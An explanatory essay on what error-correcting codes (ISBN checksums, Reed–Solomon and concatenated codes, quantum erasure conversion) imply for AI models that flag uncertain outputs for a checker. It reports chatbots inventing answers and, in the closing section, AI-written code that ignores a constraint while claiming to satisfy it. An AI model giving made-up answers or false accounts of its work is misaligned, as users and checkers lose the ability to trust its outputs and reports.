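# Flagging uncertain AI outputs for a checker instead of guessing: what error-correcting codes do and do not justify

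## Errors, erasures and models that abstain

Error-correcting codes add extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can repair damage to it. The damage can be an *error*, which is a wrong symbol at an unknown position, or an *erasure*, which is a symbol marked as unreliable, whose value the receiver ignores. A standard decoding procedure can fix about twice as many erasures as errors.

People who build AI systems face a similar choice. A language model that lacks a fact can still write a plausible answer. Alternatively, the model or the software around it can mark the output as doubtful with a *flag*. In many systems a *checker* then repairs, tests or redoes the output. The checker may be a vote among several answers, a suite of software tests, a stronger model or a person. If erasures are easier to repair than errors, perhaps models should flag more and guess less. Whether the coding result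 supports that advice depends on what the checker can do and how good the flags are.

### A number with one check digit

The thirteen-digit ISBN on the back of a book shows the difference on a small scale. Its last digit is a check digit, chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of 10. MathWorld's *ISBN*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, works through the number 978-0-8493-9640-3. The first twelve digits contribute 107, so the check digit has to be 3, which brings the total to 110.

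Suppose a coffee stain covers the sixth digit, a 4. The other twelve digits contribute 98. The hidden digit counts three times, so three times its value must end in 2. Only 4 fits, so the reader can recover the digit with certainty. This works at every position, because multiplying the digits 0 to 9 by 1, or by 3, gives ten different last digits. A weight of 2 would not work, since 2 × 1 and 2 × 6 both end in 2. The University of New Brunswick's course page *ECE4253 Digital Communications* recovers a missing digit from an older ten-digit ISBN, where the total must be a multiple of 11. The nine known digits give 149 and the next multiple is 154, so the missing last digit is 5.

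Now suppose there is no stain, but a clerk has typed a 7 in place of the 4. The total is 119, which is not a multiple of 10, so the reader knows there is an error. Changing the 7 back to a 4 would fix the total, but so would changing the first digit from 9 to 0, or the last from 3 to 4. Each of the thirteen positions has exactly one substitute that makes the total a multiple of 10 again, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. According to MathWorld, the checksum detects any single wrong digit but cannot correct one whose position is unknown. The stain and the typing mistake each deprive the reader of one correct digit, and they differ only in that the stain shows which one.

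A *code* is a set of valid sequences, called *codewords*. Each valid ISBN, for example, is a codeword. *Redundancy* is whatever a codeword contains beyond the message itself, which in an ISBN is one digit. The *minimum distance* of a code, written *d*, is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ. For the ISBN, *d* is 2 because changing one digit always makes the sum invalid, but changes to two digits can cancel out.

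The lecture notes *Error Correction and Distance* (Rudra and Pfetsch, 2007) prove that a code with minimum distance *d* can detect *d* − 1 errors or fill in *d* − 1 erasures. The ISBN has a minimum distance of 2, so it can detect one error or fill in one erasure. If stains hide two digits, they can't be recovered, because for each possible value of one digit, some value of the other makes the sum come out right, and ten different numbers fit.

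Locating an error takes more distance between codewords. The simplest way to get it is to send every bit three times, so the only codewords are 000 and 111. If 010 arrives and at most one bit is wrong, a majority vote recovers the 0.

### Decoding in two stages

In most communication systems, damage to a symbol is not as visible as a coffee stain on a page, so some component has to decide whether the symbol is doubtful.

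*Concatenated Codes* (Forney, 1965), an MIT doctoral thesis, studied a design in which that decision arises naturally. Long codes protect messages well, but decoding them in one step takes too much computation, so Forney put one code inside another and split the decoding into two stages. The *inner decoder* takes the incoming signal in short blocks and decides, for each block, which symbol the sender most likely meant. A second decoder then uses the *outer code*, which adds redundancy across those symbols, to correct the first stage's errors.

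In the basic version the inner decoder passes on only its best guess for each block, without indicating how close the decision was. Forney then let it add a label marking the guess as either fully reliable or completely unreliable. The second label is an erasure, which the inner decoder would normally use when the evidence did not clearly favour one symbol. The outer decoder counts an erased symbol equally against every candidate codeword, so the inner decoder's guess for that symbol does not affect the result.

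In a small example, the outer code adds a parity bit to four message bits to make the number of ones even, and the inner code sends each of the five bits four times. The message 1001 has two ones, so the parity bit is 0 and the outer codeword is 10010. Noise then changes the second block from 0000 to 0011, which leaves the inner decoder with two votes for 0 and two for 1.

If it declares an erasure, the outer decoder receives 1?010 and fills in a 0, because the number of ones must be even. If it guesses, it is right half the time. The other half of the time, the outer decoder receives 11010, which has three ones. The odd count reveals an error, but any of the five bits could be wrong.

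The decision to erase can also be wrong, because it can discard a correct value. Suppose another block had arrived as 0001, where the majority was correct, and the inner decoder, erasing too readily, had erased that one as well. The outer decoder would then have failed, because a single parity bit can't fill two gaps.

### Abstention, selective prediction and deferral

A language model whose output goes to a checker has the same role as the inner decoder. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and the third gave the name of an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer, so in coding terms each reply was an error rather than an erasure.

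The same paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answers almost all of them and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Wrong answers and missing answers lower accuracy equally, though they are very different to a checker.

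*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines *abstention* as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. At one end is a plain "I don't know". Further along is a reply that disclaims any knowledge but still offers a guess. The first leaves the answer blank, while the second supplies a flagged value, so it becomes an erasure only if the checker ignores that value.

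Wen and colleagues also distinguish three reasons for abstaining. A question may be unanswerable, the model may have too little confidence in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. A refusal to give dangerous instructions belongs in the last group, and a checker cannot infer from it whether the answer would have been correct.

*Selective prediction* turns abstention into something measurable. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a system with two parts: a classifier, which produces an answer, and a selection function, which either releases that answer or replaces it with "don't know". Usually the selection function compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two numbers describe how the system performs. *Coverage* is the share of items it answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among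 the items it answers:

selective risk = wrong answers released ÷ all answers released

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gets seven right, with confidences of 98, 95, 93, 90, 80, 70 and 45 percent, and three wrong, with confidences of 85, 55 and 30 percent.

| Threshold | Answers released | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Selective risk | Flagged items | Flagged items that were right |
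|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 1 |
| 88% | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 6 | 3 |

Without a threshold, the checker receives three errors. With a threshold of 60 percent, the checker receives one error and three flagged items. That makes four problems instead of three, but the checker now knows where three of them are. Raising the threshold to 88 percent adds three more flags, one on the remaining error and two on correct answers.

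Real systems show the same trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a classifier that mislabeled about 6.5 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When they released only its more confident answers, which covered 79 percent of the test images, the error rate on those images was just under 1 percent.

Selective prediction does not specify what happens to the items the system leaves unanswered. *Deferral* means passing them to another decision-maker, such as a person or a stronger model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, where an algorithm removes the obvious cases and human moderators screen the rest. Their system has a classifier and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each item.

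Whether a model should defer an item to an expert depends on how likely each is to get it right. If the only aim is to avoid mistakes, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right should keep the item if the expert's chance is 50 percent and defer it if the expert's chance is 90 percent.

### Confidence that matches frequency

Thresholds act on confidence scores, so it matters whether those scores are accurate. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70 percent of the answers to which it gives 70 percent confidence are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes language models as systematically overestimating the probability that their answers are correct.

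Calibration is different from the ability to flag the right items. A model that assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for flagging because no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Another model might assign 99 percent confidence to every correct answer and 95 percent to every wrong one. It is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but flagging every answer below 97 percent would catch all of them.

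Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs scores that rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and it finds the threshold by testing on examples whose correct labels are known. Calibration matters more when someone fixes the threshold beforehand, for instance by flagging every answer scored below an 80 percent chance of being right.

### When flags could help

The argument for flagging is that it gives the checker erasures instead of the errors that guessing would produce, and erasures may be easier to repair. This works in practice only if the checker has the means to repair them, the threshold for flagging is set correctly, and the flags mark actual errors.

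The stained digit of the ISBN was recoverable because the twelve legible digits and a rule determined it. Answers to ten unrelated questions do not constrain one another, so if a model replies "I don't know" to the seventh, the other nine cannot be used to fill it in. The missing answer has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a search engine, a second model or a person, and the minimum distance of a code does not measure the time or money that will take.

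Even a checker with plenty of redundancy or reviewer time can handle only so many flags, and flagging a correct answer wastes some of that capacity. A confidence threshold that is too low lets errors through, while one that is too high produces too many flags, as in the parity example, where the over-cautious inner decoder left two gaps and the outer code could fill only one.

The argument for flagging is weakest when the flags are unrelated to errors. If three of the ten questions are flagged at random, on average 0.9 of the flags fall on wrong answers and 2.1 on right ones. The seven remaining answers still have an average error rate of 30 percent, and flagging has removed more than two right answers for every wrong one. We can't safely assume that a language model's abstentions do much better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how training examples shape abstention, cites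 large evaluations in which current models remained poor at abstaining across many kinds of unanswerable question.

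## How much a code gains when faults are marked

A standard decoder can repair about twice as many erasures as errors. This follows from a short counting argument, which Forney gave in a form that covers every code, whatever its symbols stand for. The argument depends only on the code's minimum distance *d*.

### Counting the evidence

Suppose a sender transmits a codeword *f*, and let *g* be any other codeword. Noise erases *s* symbols and changes *t* others without leaving a mark. The decoder ignores the erased positions and picks the codeword that disagrees with the remaining symbols in the fewest places. Whether it picks *f* over *g* depends on four facts:

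1. *f* and *g* differ in at least *d* positions, and only those positions help to tell them apart.
2. The erasures can remove at most *s* of them, which leaves at least *d* − *s*.
3. In the positions that are left, a correct symbol matches *f* and counts against *g*. An error counts against *f*, and in the worst case it matches *g*. The received word therefore disagrees with *g* in at least *d* − *s* − *t* places.
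4. The received word disagrees with *f* in exactly *t* places.

The decoder is certain to prefer *f* if *t* is smaller than *d* − *s* − *t*, which is the same as

2*t* + *s* < *d*

The left side of the inequality is the *distance load*. An erasure adds one to this load because it removes a position where the two codewords could be told apart. An error adds two because it removes such a position and also counts in favour of the wrong codeword. The proof holds whether or not an erased symbol was wrong, so flagging an error lowers that symbol's contribution from two to one, while flagging a correct symbol raises its contribution from zero to one.

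A small code can be built from straight lines. To send the numbers 2 and 1, the sender transmits the heights of the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Two different lines cross at most once, so any two codewords differ in at least four of the five positions, and the minimum distance *d* is 4.

If one height goes missing and another changes unnoticed, the receiver might get 1, ?, 5, 10, 9. The load is 3. Of the four visible points, three lie on the original line and no other line passes through more than two, so the decoder recovers the message.

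With two unmarked errors the load is 4, and correct decoding is no longer guaranteed. Suppose 7 and 9 become 10 and 13, so that the receiver has 1, 3, 5, 10, 13. The first three points lie on *y* = 2*x* + 1, but the first, fourth and fifth lie on *y* = 3*x* + 1, so the receiver cannot tell which line is correct. If the two damaged heights had been marked, the receiver could have found the line from the other three points, and any two of them would have been enough.

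### Thirty-two check symbols

Reed–Solomon codes, which Forney chose as his outer codes, extend the line example to curves of higher degree. The *k* symbols of a message specify a polynomial of degree less than *k*, and the codeword lists the polynomial's values at *n* points. The arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than *k* − 1 points, so the minimum distance is *n* − *k* + 1.

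One version, which various groups at NASA treated as a quasi-standard, has 255 symbols of 8 bits each. Of these, 223 carry data and 32 are redundant. The minimum distance is 33, so the decoder can handle any load up to 32:

| Erasures | Errors it can also repair | Distance load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 12 | 32 |
| 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 24 | 4 | 32 |
| 32 | 0 | 32 |

To decode a word with erasures, Guruswami and Huynh-Ngoc (2006), in *Decoding Algorithms for Justesen Code*, delete the erased positions and treat the rest as a shorter Reed–Solomon code. With 10 erasures, for example, 245 symbols remain and the distance falls to 23, which is enough to correct 11 errors. After correcting those, the decoder knows the polynomial and can compute the missing values. Forney found that handling erasures as well as errors complicated the decoding algorithm very little.

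Counting unknowns also explains the factor of two. The 32 check symbols give the decoder 32 equations. An erasure has one unknown, its value, while an error has two, its value and its position, so 32 equations are enough for 32 erasures or 16 errors. A flag supplies the position, and how much it helps depends on how hard the position would otherwise be to find.

A decoder that uses all its redundancy on erasures has none left for detecting errors. Blomqvist, Gnilke and Greferath (2020), in *On Decoding of Generalized Concatenated Codes and Matrix-Product Codes*, state Forney's result as a uniqueness theorem. For a given received word and set of erasures, at most one codeword keeps the load below *d*. If the decoder finds one, it can stop searching, but the codeword is the right one only if the true load was also below *d*. With 32 erasures, the other 223 symbols always fit exactly one polynomial,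 so if one of them is wrong, the decoder produces a wrong codeword without detecting the error. It would have detected that error with 31 erasures and corrected it with 30.

In practice, the symbols a receiver marks as doubtful are rarely all wrong, and the gain can be much smaller than a factor of two. Senger, Sidorenko and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Single-Trial Error/Erasure Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes*, simulated a code with 255 symbols, 144 of them data. The receiver erased its least reliable symbols, choosing the number that made decoding least likely to fail. With erasing, the standard decoder needed about 0.2 decibels less signal energy per bit, or 4 to 5 percent. When a signal falls midway between two neighbouring values, the receiver's guess is still right about half the time, so many of the doubtful symbols are correct and erasing them wastes some of the code's distance.

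CCSDS's *TM Synchronization and Channel Coding* (2020), a report from the space agencies' data standards committee, puts the gain from adding an outer Reed–Solomon code to an inner code at about 2 decibels. The settings differ, but in these two cases the redundancy contributed far more than the flags.

### Decoders with a lower price for errors

The factor of two assumes that the decoder must return a single answer and that this answer must be right for every pattern of faults within the limit. Relaxing either requirement can reduce the redundancy needed to handle each error.

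Senger, Sidorenko and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Single–Trial Error/Erasure Decoding for Binary Codes*, describe a general decoder that succeeds when

*λ* × errors + erasures ≤ *d* − 1

where *λ* is greater than 1 and at most 2. This is the price ratio, the number of erasures that one error costs. The standard decoder has a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1.5, a code with distance 33 could repair 21 errors instead of 16, but still no more than 32 erasures.

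One way to reach such a ratio is to let the decoder return more than one answer. In the example with two lines, it could return both and leave the choice to whatever uses its output. This is called *list decoding*. *Improved Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Algebraic-Geometry Codes* (Guruswami and Sudan, 1999) gives an efficient list-decoding algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes. The algorithm treats the received symbols as points in a plane and constructs a curve that passes through every point several times. If a polynomial matches enough of the points, its graph must be part of that curve, so factoring the curve's equation reveals every candidate. The method also works when some of the symbols are missing.

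How much this helps depends on the code's redundancy. The table applies a formula from Senger and colleagues' paper on Reed–Solomon codes to three codes of length 255, assuming the list decoder performs at its theoretical best.

| Data symbols out of 255 | Erasures it can repair | Errors, standard decoder | Errors, list decoder | Erasures per error, list decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 223 | 32 | 16 | 17 | 1.9 |
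| 144 | 111 | 55 | 64 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 223 | 111 | 166 | 1.3 |

For the code with 223 data symbols, list decoding corrects 17 errors, compared with 16 for the standard decoder. When a code consists mostly of redundancy, list decoding uses only slightly more of it to correct an error than to correct an erasure.

The number of correctable errors a list decoder loses per erasure also changes as erasures accumulate. With 144 data symbols, each of the first few erasures reduces the number of errors the list decoder can correct by about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the standard decoder. Converting an error into an erasure therefore helps the list decoder less. Senger and colleagues simulated this code and found that erasing doubtful symbols brought the list decoder a negligible benefit.

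*Optimal Threshold-Based Multi-Trial Error/Erasure Decoding with the Guruswami-Sudan Algorithm* (Senger, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2011) gives the best erasing policy for any ratio between 1 and 2. For the same code, the best fixed ratio for a single decoding attempt was about 1.69. The paper also shows that as the ratio falls, the receiver should generally erase fewer symbols, because avoiding errors gains less. A standard decoder that tried slightly more erasure patterns could fail less often than the more elaborate decoder.

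The same paper mentions *interleaved* codes, in which several codewords are sent together and a burst of noise damages the same positions in all of them. With ℓ codewords, an unmarked error uses up (ℓ + 1)/ℓ times as many check symbols as an erasure. For example, if two codewords with 32 check symbols each share their damaged positions, the decoder has 64 equations. Each damaged position adds three unknowns, its location and two values, so the decoder can correct 21 of them. The limit for erasures is still 32, and the ratio is 1.5. With ten codewords it is 1.1. Such a decoder can fail on a small share of fault patterns, so correction is not guaranteed. Flagging a position is less valuable in these codes because the decoder has to find it only once for all the codewords.

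### Random faults and the size of the alphabet

Many systems need to work nearly all the time but don't need a guarantee against the worst case. If faults are random, the relevant measure for these systems is *capacity*, the largest share of transmitted symbols that can carry data rather than redundancy while sufficiently long codes still make decoding failures as rare as desired.

If a share *ε* of the symbols is erased at random, the necessary redundancy is simply *ε*. For errors, Weidmann and Lechner (2009), in *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels*, give the capacity for symbols of *m* bits, assuming that all wrong values are equally likely. Their formula implies that

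redundancy for errors = [*h*(*ε*) + *ε* log₂(2^*m* − 1)] ÷ *m*

where *h*(*ε*) = −*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*). Dividing by *ε* gives the price ratio:

ratio = [*h*(*ε*)/*ε* + log₂(2^*m* − 1)] ÷ *m*

The two terms in the brackets have a simple meaning. The term *h*(*ε*)/*ε* is the number of bits, per fault, that it takes to specify where the faults are. The other term is the number of bits it takes to specify which of the possible wrong values replaced the right one. An erasure needs no bits for its location and *m* bits for its value. At a fault rate of 1 percent, the numbers are as follows:

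| Symbol size | Bits to locate an error | Bits to correct its value | Total for an error | Total for an erasure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 8 bits (256 values) | 8.1 | 8.0 | 16.1 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 64 bits | 8.1 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 64 | 1.13 |

A flag is extremely valuable when symbols are single bits, because once the decoder knows which bit is wrong, it can correct it by flipping it. With 64-bit symbols, a flag saves only about a ninth of the redundancy, because little of the redundancy goes to locating the error.

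The ratio for 8-bit symbols happens to be 2.0 at this fault rate. If one symbol in a thousand is faulty, each fault takes more bits to locate, 11.4, so the ratio is 2.4 for 8-bit symbols and 11.4 for single bits. If one in ten is faulty, the ratios are 1.6 and 4.7.

Errors in a large alphabet are easier to notice because a random wrong value is unlikely to fit the code's checks. Weidmann and Lechner analyse a decoder that uses this fact. It starts with the first bit of every symbol and corrects those bits with a code of their own. A wrong first bit shows that the whole symbol is faulty, so the decoder treats the symbol's other bits as erased. It then moves on to the second bits, and so on.

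About half of the faulty symbols have a wrong first bit, and about half of the rest have a wrong second bit. With 8-bit symbols, the decoder has located 94 percent of the faulty ones after four layers. Discarding the later bits of those symbols loses no information, because each is as likely to be wrong as right. Weidmann and Lechner proved that this procedure reaches capacity with ideal codes for each layer. The decoder in effect produces its own flags, so an outside flag would only remove the need to find the first wrong bit.

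This advantage disappears if the faults are deliberate. *The Capacity of Online (Causal) q-ary Error-Erasure Channels* (2016) considers an adversary who sees the symbols as they are sent and decides which to damage. For large alphabets, the capacity is 1 − 2*p* if the adversary can change a share *p* of the symbols, and 1 − *p* if the adversary can only erase that share. Errors again reduce capacity twice as much as erasures, because the adversary can choose errors that all support the same wrong codeword, which is the worst case in Forney's proof. This ratio of two depends on requiring a single answer. Over large alphabets, list decoding, which allows several answers, can in principle bring the ratio close to one even against an adversary.

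A language model's mistakes need not behave like random noise or like an adversary's choices. The three chatbots that expanded "PGGB" gave three different wrong answers, so a checker comparing them would have known without any flags that at least two were wrong. If all three had made the same plausible mistake, their agreement would have made it look correct, and a flag would have been much more useful. The coding theorem does not show that an unflagged AI mistake is twice as hard for a checker to correct as a flagged one. That ratio would have to come from measurements of the checker and the mistakes it receives.

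### Making faults visible in quantum computers

Engineers can sometimes change a system to make its faults visible. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits. Qubits are easily disturbed, so an error-correcting code spreads the information of one *logical* qubit over several physical ones. According to *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review of machines that hold each qubit in a single atom, minimum distance sets the same limits on errors and erasures in quantum codes as in ordinary ones.

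Wu, Kolkowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Erasure conversion for fault-tolerant quantum computing in alkaline earth Rydberg atom arrays*, proposed a way to turn most errors in a quantum computer made of atoms into erasures. To make two atoms interact, the machine briefly excites them to a high-energy state called a Rydberg state, and most faults occur when an atom decays from that state too early. In the proposed design, each qubit is stored in two unusual energy levels of a ytterbium atom, chosen so that about 95 percent of these decays leave the atom in some other level. Light tuned to those other levels makes the atoms in them glow without disturbing the rest. The machine then replaces each glowing atom with a fresh one and sends its location to the decoder.

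The authors estimated that 98 percent of the faults would be detectable, allowing for atoms that fall back into the qubit levels partway through an operation and are then excited again. They simulated the effect on the *surface code*, which arranges qubits in a grid. Its *threshold* is the fault rate below which a larger grid makes the logical qubit more reliable. The threshold was 0.937 percent per two-qubit operation without conversion, 4.15 percent with 98 percent of faults converted, and 5.13 percent with all of them converted. This gain of more than a factor of four can exceed the guarantee's factor of two because the threshold describes random faults, to which the guarantee's factor does not apply.

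For a surface code with distance 5, it takes at least three errors or five erasures to cause a failure. Halving the fault rate therefore cuts failures by a factor of about 8 for errors and 32 for erasures. When 98 percent of errors were converted to erasures, the simulated factor was about 20. Matching that with unmarked errors would take a code with distance 7 and nearly twice as many qubits.

The advantage shrinks again at very low fault rates. As the rate falls, combinations of five erasures become rare much faster than combinations of three errors, so the 2 percent of faults that remain unmarked eventually cause most of the failures.

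Experiments have begun to test the idea. Earlier demonstrations mostly discarded runs with a detected fault, which improves the remaining results but doesn't correct the faults. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Logical qubits with erasure conversion using metastable neutral atoms*, used the location of the faults to correct them. Their code has four physical qubits and distance 2, so like the ISBN it can detect one error or fill in one erasure. If the four measured values had odd parity and exactly one atom was marked as erased, the decoder flipped that atom's value.

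Counting every run, the probability of recovering the correct logical state rose from 87.4 to 90.2 percent, which removed a little over a fifth of the failures. The code used cannot correct any unmarked error. The logical state of idle qubits also decayed about half as fast as without the erasure information.

In the experiment, only about 38 percent of the errors in two-qubit operations appeared as erasures, still far below the proposal's 98 percent. Zhang and colleagues cite a prediction that this share would raise the surface code's threshold from 0.94 to 1.45 percent, a gain of about half. They also tried using the marks to avoid damaged parts. From four spare blocks of atoms, the machine picked two without a detected erasure and used them to transfer a logical qubit. Among the runs that passed the code's other checks, the success rate rose only from 77.1 to 80.2 percent, because most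 of the remaining faults were unmarked errors.

The timing of the mark also matters. *Low-Overhead Surface Code with Delayed Atom-Loss Detection via Pauli Envelope* (2026) distinguishes an erasure, which the machine detects at once, from the loss of an atom that the machine detects only when it tries to measure the atom. In the second case, the measurement identifies the missing atom for the decoder but not when it was lost, and none of the operations that should have involved the atom after its loss took place.

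*Correlated Atom Loss as a Resource for Quantum Error Correction* (Perrin, Roger and Pupillo, 2026) uses the pattern of losses to estimate when atoms were lost. Two atoms that take part in the same operation may disappear together, so if both are missing, that operation is a likely time for the loss. In simulations, a decoder that used these correlations tolerated a loss rate of 4 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for a decoder that treated each loss separately, and reduced logical errors by up to a factor of ten.

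## What the downstream checker must be able to do

A code can repair a marked fault only because the sender added redundancy before the damage occurred. Most collections of answers from a language model have no such redundancy. If a model answers 100 unrelated questions, two complete sets of answers can both be possible and differ in a single place, which in coding terms means a minimum distance of 1. Standard decoding then can't repair even one erasure. Turning errors into erasures gains nothing by itself, because the checker can repair neither using only the other answers, so the right answer to a flagged question has to come from outside the set.

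Checkers get that answer in different ways. Some work it out from related items, and some rerun the same model. Others test every output and send back the ones that fail. Still others, usually people or stronger models, redo the flagged items and never receive the rest. How much harm an error or a flag does depends on the type of checker.

### One invoice and four checkers

Suppose a language model extracts 100 amounts from a wholesaler's invoice for ten products delivered to ten shops. If the invoice contains nothing else, the amounts are as independent as the 100 unrelated answers. But it may also include a total for each product, a total for each shop and a grand total. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, used such totals to catch mistakes made by parallel computers, and proved that a table with these totals has a minimum distance of 4.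 Changing one amount also changes its product total, its shop total and the grand total, so two valid tables can't differ in fewer than four places.

With a distance of 4, the checker can handle any load up to 3, such as three flagged amounts, or one unmarked error and one flagged amount. If only one amount is wrong, exactly one row and one column fail to add up, and the wrong amount is where they cross. The size of the discrepancy gives the correction, so the checker doesn't need a flag on that amount.

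Two wrong amounts can be harder to locate than one. Say the model reads the bread for shop 3 and the milk for shop 7 as 10 euros too high each. The bread and milk rows are now each off by 10, and so are the columns for shops 3 and 7. The sums would look the same if the mistakes were in the bread for shop 7 and the milk for shop 3. If the model flags the bread for shop 3, the checker can ignore that amount. The milk row and the column for shop 7 are still off, and they cross at the other mistake. After correcting that mistake, the checker can compute the ignored amount from the bread row.

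The table shows what happens to these two errors with different checkers, assuming that any second attempt is right.

| Checker | Neither error flagged | One flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column totals | Repair not guaranteed | Both repaired | Both repaired |
| New extraction of flagged amounts | Two errors remain | One remains | None remain |
| Test that catches every wrong amount | Both detected | Both detected | Both detected |
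| Clerk who looks up flagged amounts | Two errors remain | One remains | None remain |

Flagging the first error lets a checker with totals make two more repairs and the clerk make one more, but it doesn't help the checker with a perfect test detect any more errors.

The totals help only if the model reads them from the page. If it instead adds up the amounts it extracted, the totals will always match those amounts, even when some are wrong.

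### Redundancy that determines the missing item

When a checker relies on redundancy, each wrong or flagged output uses up part of its capacity for repair, which is set by the code's minimum distance. The checker can repair outputs with almost no loss until that capacity runs out, after which repair may fail altogether.

The guaranteed budget can understate what flags achieve. Statistical offices face the reverse problem, because they remove confidential figures from published tables and don't want readers to work them out from the totals. Fischetti and Salazar's *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints* gives a table of investments in which one row reads 8, 19 and 22, with a total of 49. Removing only the 22 hides nothing, since 49 − 8 − 19 = 22. The office therefore removes the 8 as well, along with the figure below each, leaving four blanks at the corners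 of a rectangle. A reader can then tell only that the confidential figure lies between 5 and 30.

Blanks are a problem only when they form a closed loop like this rectangle, where one can move from blank to blank, alternating between rows and columns, and return to the start. Kao's *Data Security Equals Graph Connectivity* presents this as a theorem by Dan Gusfield. If all the totals on the invoice are legible, the checker can fill in as many as 19 blanks, for example the whole first row and the whole first column. If four of the 100 amounts are flagged at random, the chance that they form a rectangle is about 1 in 1,900. With ten random flags, the chance of any closed loop is still below 1 in 8. If a rectangle does occur, a clerk needs to look up only one of the four amounts, and the checker can then compute the other three.

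The invoice came with its totals, but for most tasks someone would have to create the redundancy. *Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how to do this for calculations spread over many machines. To square 3 and 5, for example, a coordinator can continue the sequence to 7, 9 and 11 and give each of five machines one number. The machines return 9, 25, 49, 81 and 121. These results lie on a parabola, and any three of them determine it, so the coordinator can do without two of the results or correct one wrong result. In general, covering a missing result takes one extra machine and correcting a wrong one takes two, the same ratio as in standard decoding.

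This works because squaring turns a straight line into a parabola, and the method extends to any polynomial calculation. Neural networks are not polynomials of this kind, so *Parity Models* (Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman, 2019) introduces ParM, a system that uses a second network to supply the redundancy. ParM adds two images pixel by pixel and gives the sum to this "parity model", which is trained to output the sum of the two predictions. If one prediction does not arrive in time, ParM reconstructs it by subtracting the other from the parity model's output. In image classification and speech recognition, the reconstructed predictions were at most 6.5 percent less accurate than the originals would have been. In the harder task of drawing boxes around birds, the average overlap with the correct box fell from 0.945 to 0.674.

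ParM repairs only erasures, such as late predictions, which are easy to notice. A prediction that arrives on time goes straight to the user, even if it is wrong. *GhostServe* (2026) also uses erasure coding, in its case to protect the servers that run language models against hardware and software failures. If the model has written something false, recovering its lost data restores the false text too.

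ParM and the method of Yu and colleagues both need redundancy in the inputs before the computation starts. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (2026) describes the same arrangement for general functions, in which a central machine mixes the inputs and workers compute on the mixtures. There is no obvious way to mix two legal questions so that the answer to one can be recovered from the answer to the other and the answer to the mixture.

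### Trying the same item again

A receiver that cannot repair a message can request it again. Lin and Kasami (1986), in *A Cascaded Coding Scheme for Error Control and Its Performance Analysis*, studied a two-stage scheme for links with satellites and spacecraft. When the second stage detects errors it cannot correct, the receiver discards the block and requests a retransmission. If retransmission is impossible, it passes the block on "with alarm". However, the first stage can mistake a badly damaged piece for a different valid one and leave it unmarked. If the second stage misses the error too, the receiver does not request a retransmission.

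For an AI system, the equivalent is to run the model again on a flagged item. In the invoice example, replacing a flagged amount takes one new reading. Without flags, the checker would have to reread all 100 amounts and compare the results. If the two wrong amounts come out right this time and the others stay the same, there will be two disagreements, and a third reading can settle each of them. Repairing the two errors then takes 102 extra readings, or 51 per error, compared with one per flag. The number of readings per error rises as errors become rarer.

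The calculation assumes that a second attempt probably won't repeat the first one's mistake. Noise on a radio link usually changes between transmissions, but a smudged 7 that looks like a 1 will still look like a 1 on the next reading. Repeated readings may then all give the same wrong amount, and there is no clear limit on how many it would take to find the error.

### Verifiers that find faults themselves

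Some checkers can tell whether an output is faulty without knowing the right answer. A test suite runs a program and checks whether it behaves as required, and a proof checker examines each step of a formal proof. A failed test acts as a flag, so the checker in effect turns the errors it catches into erasures, even if the model didn't flag them.

The model's own flag can then save only the time it takes to run the test. Suppose a test run takes one minute and rewriting a program takes ten. A wrong program without a flag takes 12 minutes to handle: one to test it, ten to rewrite it and one to test the new version. If the checker discards a flagged program untested, replacing it takes 11 minutes, so a wrong program takes 12/11, or about 1.1, times as long to handle without a flag as with one. But if the flagged program was correct, testing it would have taken only one minute. Skipping the test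 therefore saves time on average only if more than 10/11 of the flagged programs, about 91 percent, are wrong. It is usually safer to test the flagged programs before the others, so that failures are found sooner.

All this assumes that the tests catch every fault. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented content in AI-written code, points out that code with invented content often compiles and runs. A model may substitute a different algorithm for the requested one, insert a plausible but wrong constant, or ignore a constraint while claiming to satisfy it. Tests often miss these faults. A proof checker can also confirm a proof of a statement that differs slightly from the one the user meant. A flag that points to such a fault helps detect what the verifier would miss, so flags are most useful where the verifier is weak.

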